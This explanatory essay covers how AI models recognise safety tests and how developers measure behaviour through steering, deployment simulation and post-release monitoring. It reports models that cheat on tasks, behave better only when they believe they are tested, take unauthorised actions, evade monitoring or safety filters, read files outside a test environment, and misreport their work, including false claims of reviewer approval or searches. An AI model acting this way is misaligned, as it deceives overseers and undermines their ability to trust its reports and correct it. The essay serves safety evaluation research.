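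Making the test more severe may not help either. A higher test pressure gives stronger evidence about cracks in a vessel that passes. With an AI test, a more extreme scenario gives the model more reason to misbehave, but it can also look less realistic, as the murder and blackmail scenarios did to Haiku 4.5.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To check whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers change what the model believes about its situation, keep the rest of the test the same and compare the results.

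Researchers can try to make a model behave in a test as it would in deployment by steering it, which means suppressing or strengthening a pattern of its internal activity while it runs. They checked this method on a model they had trained to add type hints, a kind of label, to Python code in tests but not in deployment, so they already knew its habits. Steering the model towards deployment made it add fewer hints, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

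Steering has usually revealed a moderate effect in ordinary models. Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that in some of these trials the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Ivanov quotes a finding that suppressing one pattern in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random patterns had much less effect, so the increase was probably not just a side effect of interfering with the model.

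The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is hard to interpret because awareness of being tested may have made the other models' results look better too.

Results for later models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5, even though it mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors.

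A simpler approach is to tell the model that it is in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried this at OpenAI with tests of how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

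Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' test results with their decisions in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged the test's purpose, which suggests that they were trying to pass a different test from the one they were taking. These tests made the models look less safe than they were, whereas the usual worry is that tests make models look safer.

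peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a much larger effect in one recent model. The experiment used a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, since it took a couple of days and used a single task. The added line also hints at what the test is for, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose matters more than the mere fact of a test.

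If the effect is real, a tester who used the version with the extra line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating in the other version by a factor of about five, and Fable 5.1's by less than a tenth. A company therefore cannot assume that awareness of being tested is harmless in a new model just because it was harmless in the last one.

Recognising a test can also shift a model's behaviour in either direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes what investigators found inside an early version. In some transcripts, the model privately treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, it concluded that the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. An average over both kinds of transcript could show almost no effect even if individual results shifted in both directions.

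Anthropic could settle much of this for its newest model. As cheema points out, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure measures how often awareness shaped a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse.

### Tests built from real conversations

A test built from real use gives the model far fewer signs that it is being tested. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the bad replies. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

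Sampling from real traffic also nearly meets the condition for the 3/n bound. If none of 100,000 simulated replies showed a given misbehaviour, the bound would put its rate below about 0.003%, at least for the kinds of conversation in the sample. The team excluded business customers, developers' own software and any conversation with an attached file, so its results are weaker evidence about those uses.

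The researchers could check their forecasts because OpenAI later released the models. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and lying about tool use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In 13 cases, the rate of forbidden content changed by at least half. Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty.

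For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation did better mainly where the rates changed substantially. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The conversations were realistic enough, but the simulated environment differed from the one in the real product. A realistic test also needs the model's tools to respond as they do in real use.

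This is a serious problem for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so the team had a second model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the second model the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

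Deployment simulation is weakest on rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including. Difficult, artificial scenarios are still necessary for these cases, even though models more easily recognise them as tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside testers generally cannot see private conversations, so the best evidence is often available only to the company that made the model. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead. Forecasts based on these chats were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is useful but not much better than chance.

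Testers can also make artificial scenarios more realistic. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming that models could not distinguish from real data. Ivanov also found that the measures in Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, work well at stopping models from mentioning tests, but that models can still identify the transcripts as tests when asked directly. A tester who reads only the model's reasoning could therefore wrongly conclude that a scenario is realistic because the model no longer mentions tests.

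### Monitoring after release

Developers can monitor a model while people use it, which leaves no gap between test and use for the period observed. Monitoring has found problems that earlier tests missed or could not measure. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks after it misbehaved. The company turned the incidents into tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave better in production. This is good evidence that tests built from real failures are relevant to real use, although they can only cover failures that have already happened.

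Reported rates of misbehaviour vary widely depending on what is counted. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's replies inside the company, it found that the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions with various AI agents. About 2% of sessions included a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% included a severe case of overstating success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The two sets of figures may be closer than they look, because a session contains many replies. If each session had 200 replies, one bad reply in 2% of sessions would be 0.01% of all replies.

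A monitor also misses some failures. If it catches a share s of all failures and finds none in n conversations, the true failure rate is below about 3/(sn). With a million conversations and a monitor that catches half of the failures, the limit is 6 in a million instead of 3. But s is hard to measure for the behaviour that matters most. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less openly. Their evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour comes from one fairly common example, calculator hacking.

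Anthropic says that outside testers, rather than its internal behaviour tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. After earlier incidents during cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.
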